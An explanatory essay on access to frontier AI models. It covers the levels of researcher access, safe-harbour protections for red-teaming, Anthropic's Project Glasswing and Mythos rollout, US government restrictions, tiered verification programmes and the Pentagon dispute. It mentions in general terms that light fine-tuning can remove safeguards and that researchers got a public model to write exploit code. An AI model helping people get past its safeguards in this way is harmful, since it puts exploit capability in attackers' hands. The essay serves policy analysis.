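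### What a researcher can test

Model access is permission to use or examine a model. It ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal parameters. The table lists the main levels.

| What the researcher gets | What the researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Look for harmful answers and for tricks that get past the safeguards |
| The probability of each possible next word | Measure how close the model came to a different answer |
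| Further training on the researcher's own examples | Check whether a little training removes the safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Find out what the model could do for someone who got round them |
| The internal parameters | Trace the causes of a behaviour, and alter the model to test the explanation |

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000. A researcher who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, although the model would comply about 1,000 times in a million requests. A researcher who can see the model's output probabilities might notice the weakness after one request.

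Even a refusal is hard to interpret at the lowest level of access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the model may have declined, a separate filter may have caught the question, or the website may have cut off the answer. Researchers also need a version of the model that stays the same, because they can't repeat an experiment once the developer has changed the model.

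Developers of closed models rarely grant the higher levels of access, partly because they fear theft. Anyone can download an open model and study it at all of these levels. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that outside safety research focused mostly on Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's widely available models, so the public knew least about the models hardest to access.

### Permission that a company can withdraw

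Safety researchers often have to do what a developer's terms of service forbid, such as trying to get past safeguards. Companies mostly tolerated this, but Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. One was the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation.

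A company that can suspend researchers' accounts has the same power over them that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, because it controls their access as the factories controlled the auditors' fees. Losing one account can end several projects, so a cautious researcher may choose a subject less embarrassing to the company. Longpre and colleagues heard of such choices in informal conversations, which can't show how much research the threat of suspension has prevented. Companies also have a legitimate reason to suspend people, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends the same questions as someone who wants the weapon.

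Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research if they followed set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. The company would no longer be the only judge of good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not penalise researchers' accounts for such work. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

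Criminals might pose as researchers. The paper responds that the legal protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. This works well for research on biased or plagiarised output, but less well for instructions on making a pathogen, because the instructions would have spread long before a court ruled. Approval in advance therefore suits the most dangerous subjects better.

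OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for reporting ways to bypass the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Independent researchers can also apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes safeguards for security work. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw that access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues had objected to almost the same wording two years earlier.

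The law does little to help independent researchers study AI models. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts, but they work on the Office's questions rather than their own. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for large online platforms by letting researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the platform a request for data. A similar rule for AI models would let a regulator, rather than the developer, decide which researchers get access.

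### Project Glasswing

The safe harbour proposal covers models that are already on sale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

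Finding a flaw in a program helps defenders fix it and attackers exploit it, so Anthropic first gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 named partners were the cloud and software companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

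There was a good case for starting with major software organisations, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, it protects millions of people outside Glasswing. But several of the partners, including Google, had invested in Anthropic. This doesn't show favouritism, since any sensible list of critical software would include Google's, but the question would not have arisen if an independent body had chosen the partners.

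European institutions were the most prominent bodies without access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access because European banks ran software in which Mythos had found flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. After several meetings and a trip to San Francisco by Commission officials, Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give ENISA access, but the two sides still had to settle the terms.

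The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, suggested in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that Glasswing could establish a useful norm of giving defenders a dangerous capability before attackers get it. But it also asked who counts as a defender, since the first places went to companies "already large enough to be in the room". CEPS argued that the EU was merely waiting its turn if it had to ask a private American company to show it a threat to its own infrastructure. The EU's AI Act wouldn't have solved this problem, because it gives European banks no right to use a model to repair their software.

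On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time.

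### What the US government did

The Trump administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself when Dario Amodei visited the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Yet by the end of the month it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

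On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version of Mythos, but with filters that blocked risky security requests and passed them to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

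The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the government withdrew a product from users worldwide over an ability that other models on the market already had. This is the company's account, and the government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often than before.

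Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result "an ad hoc regulatory environment".

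### From invitations to applications

Anthropic then widened access in two ways. From August, business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product that returned a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers couldn't give the model their own instructions, which made it much harder to misuse, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, the company opened direct access to applicants through its three-tier verification programme.

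| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

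OpenAI runs a similar scheme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which is meant to remove obstacles for defenders while still banning data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. Alongside it, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams with a proven record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI has named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants. It gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to some organisations to use and to the American and British government testing institutes to study.

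When two companies run separate schemes, a defender whom one wrongly refuses can apply to the other, but so can an attacker. If each company mistakenly approves 5% of impostors and the mistakes are independent, an impostor who applies to both has an almost 10% chance of being approved by at least one.

### A hospital supplier applies

A hypothetical company with 30 employees supplies patient-record software to every hospital in a country of 2 million people. In April 2026 it asks for access to Mythos Preview, hoping to find the flaws in its software before criminals do.

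If Anthropic had decided alone, the supplier probably wouldn't have got access. Glasswing was invitation-only, and even after the June expansion a typical partner protected 50 times the country's population. Judged by the number of people affected, an attack that closed every hospital in the country would look small. Still, there are reasons to prefer larger suppliers. If places are scarce, a supplier to hospitals in several large countries can protect more patients with the same access, and a company of 30 people may find it harder to keep hackers away from the model.

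Anthropic also knew better than anyone what Mythos could do and how people might misuse it, but it had no special knowledge of how much a small country depends on one supplier.

A review board could have asked the country's health ministry. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two Stanford colleagues proposed such a board in 2022 for researchers who wanted access to models. Applicants would explain the purpose of their work, the access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would then advise the developer, which would make the final decision. The board would need a wider remit to consider the supplier's request, because the supplier isn't doing research. If the board recommended access, Anthropic could still refuse, but it would have to reject the advice of people with no stake in its business.

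But a board would struggle with the number of applicants. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need advanced security tools. A board that decided 20 cases every working day would take about 20 years to decide 100,000. Delay is also dangerous in individual cases. If attackers will have a comparable model in six months, a two-month review takes a third of the time a software supplier has for repairing its product. A board would do better to set the criteria and hear disputed cases, leaving routine applications to the model's developer.

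Government approval has other strengths. Intelligence agencies may know which applicants are fronts for criminals, and voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Anthropic itself has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

For this supplier, though, the government with power over Anthropic is foreign. The June order would have cut off the supplier's staff because of their nationality, and the first approvals that followed went to American organisations. Governments also have their own interests. A spy agency may want a flaw in foreign software to stay unfixed, and a government that uses the model itself may not want to share scarce computing power.

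### The dispute with the Pentagon

The American government is also a customer of Anthropic, and it wanted fewer limits on how it could use the company's models. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but gave up most of its other restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI would do for surveillance.

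On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

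Two courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits or seeing how the Pentagon used the model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

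The Pentagon had a serious point, because voters chose the government that commands the army and did not elect Anthropic to set limits on surveillance. But a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them.

The dispute also points to a risk of requiring government approval. Axios reported that by late April, with the Pentagon's label still in force, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass it and use Mythos. A developer that needs a government's approval for its releases will find it hard to refuse that government as a customer. If governments are to approve access, the agency in charge should therefore be separate from the military and any other department that buys the models.

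### Published criteria and a right of appeal

The hospital supplier would do best under published criteria. Since October it could apply for Defense Access, which has no minimum size for applicants, and expect an answer in about two days. It would have to prove its identity, describe its security work, use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys every week. It could then work on its own software, but would need separate approval to do security work for the hospitals. The price has also fallen, with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listing the current version at less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost once a participant's free credits ran out.

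However, these rules came six months after Glasswing began, too late to help the supplier, which had asked for early access. To help such applicants next time, a developer would have to publish its criteria before it finished training the next dangerous model. It could do this without knowing the model's exact capabilities, because most of the criteria concern the applicant.

If Anthropic turns the supplier down, the supplier can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the programme's rules mention no appeal to anyone else. An outside panel with a short deadline could ask for the reasons and overrule a bad refusal. Impostors can also use published criteria to learn which documents to forge, so Anthropic might keep some of its checks secret from everyone but the panel.

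The harder problem is deciding who is responsible for mistakes. If the panel orders Anthropic to admit the supplier, and thieves then use the supplier's account to attack other hospitals, Anthropic will say it advised against admitting the supplier. A law that created a right of appeal would have to settle in advance who pays for the damage. If the developer had to pay for damage caused by the panel's decisions, it would have good reason to fight every appeal.
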